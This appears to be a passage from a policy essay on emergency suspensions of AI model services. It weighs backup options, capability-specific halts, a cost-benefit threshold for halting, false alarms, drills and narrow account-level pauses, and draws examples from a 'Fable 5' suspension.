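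A backup model from the same provider would have worked during the Fable 5 suspension, but it would not help if the provider halted all its models. A rival's model would still be available unless the emergency affected the whole industry. However, the rival may not have enough spare chips if all of a large provider's customers switch at once. An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware is the most dependable backup, but usually the most expensive to keep ready.

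The provider can also halt one capability and leave the rest running. Anthropic already does this for individual requests. According to its support pages, when its filters block Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 from answering a biology question, an Opus model can answer instead. In an emergency, a provider could use the same method to switch off hacking capabilities for all users while accountants and translators kept using the service.

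This would not have helped Hugging Face's responders, because defenders need the same hacking skills that a provider would switch off during a wave of break-ins. The provider would have to exempt known defenders, or at least warn them in time to load a backup.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how these costs should affect the decision. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm still to come if nobody acts, *r* the share of that harm that a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of halting.

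Whoever halts pays *C* whether or not the alarm is real. If it is real, the halt prevents harm worth *rL*, so its expected benefit is *p* × *rL*. A halt is worthwhile when that is more than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The following numbers are illustrative:

| Type of halt | *C* as a share of *L* | *r* | Halt if the chance of a real emergency exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something like a market halt | 1 per cent | 0.9 | About 1 per cent |
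| AI service, with nearly all copies within reach | 10 per cent | 0.9 | 11 per cent |
| AI service, with many copies out of reach | 10 per cent | 0.2 | 50 per cent |

An exchange can halt on a weak signal because the halt causes little loss and stops all the trading. An AI provider that can prevent only a fifth of the harm needs an even chance that the emergency is real to justify a halt, although the halt causes no more loss than it would if the provider could stop every copy of the model.

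Under this rule, some halts are never worthwhile. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in the Amazon report, *r* was close to zero. With *r* at 0.05 and *C* at a tenth of *L*, the threshold is 200 per cent, so even certainty that the threat was real would not have justified the suspension.

*L* includes only harm still to come, so it shrinks as an attacker finishes copying files, while *C* grows with every hour the service is down. A halt that was worthwhile on Monday may not be by Tuesday, so the provider should recalculate the threshold before extending the halt.

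People will disagree about the numbers to use in the rule, especially when *L* includes deaths. The rule also treats *C* and *L* as if the same person bore both. But a company that halts its own service loses revenue and may break contracts, while much of the harm from an attack falls on strangers, so the company will tend to wait too long. An official who orders a halt doesn't bear its cost but may be blamed for a disaster, so they have a reason to act too soon. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance what evidence would trigger a restriction, and write the possibility into their customers' contracts. That would reduce the temptation to act too late or too soon, because nobody would be setting the threshold under pressure.

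### False alarms, drills and narrow halts

When attacks are rare, even good monitoring may raise a thousand alarms for each real attack. With *r* at 0.9, halting in response to an alarm is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.09 per cent of the harm at stake. Pausing a single task may well meet that condition, but halting the whole service almost never would.

Repeated false alarms also cause harm that the rule leaves out. Staff start to ignore warnings, and customers look for a provider that halts less often or a model that nobody can halt. Fortune (2026) reported that many more US companies were talking about open models after the Fable 5 suspension. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States.

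Talk about open models may not lead to adoption, and cheaper Chinese models were already popular before June. But if customers do switch, the next halt will reach fewer copies, so an unnecessary halt can make a later, necessary one less effective. In the example of an AI service with nearly all copies within reach, a fall in *r* from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise the threshold from 11 to 17 per cent.

Supporters of halts can reply that drills could lower *C*, the cost of a full halt. Stock exchange rules require designated trading firms to take part in a test of the market-wide halt at least once a year. An AI provider could similarly switch off a model for ten minutes on an announced date. A hospital whose backup failed during the drill would have time to fix it before a real emergency. If drills halved *C*, the threshold would fall from 11 per cent to between 5 and 6.

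Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79 per cent had no tested way to stop a running agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but even half that figure would be worrying. More practice would help, though short drills can show only whether a backup starts, not whether a company could work with it for 18 days.

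Narrow halts can lower the cost further, and they can be worthwhile even if they prevent only part of the damage. Suppose an alarm concerns an attack that would do $100 million of damage. Halting the whole service for a week would cost $10 million and prevent 90 per cent of the damage, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real attack exceeded 11 per cent. Pausing a few hundred suspicious accounts for two hours would cost $100,000. If that prevented half the damage, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent.

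The provider could halt the accounts first, use the two hours to investigate, and halt more if the evidence became stronger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its own tests follows similar reasoning, since pausing a test does little harm while staff find out whether an alert is real.

A partial halt only works if the provider can quickly identify which accounts to stop. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans on 12 June, so an order that covered only some of its customers cut off all of them. Drills would need to include partial halts as well as full ones.
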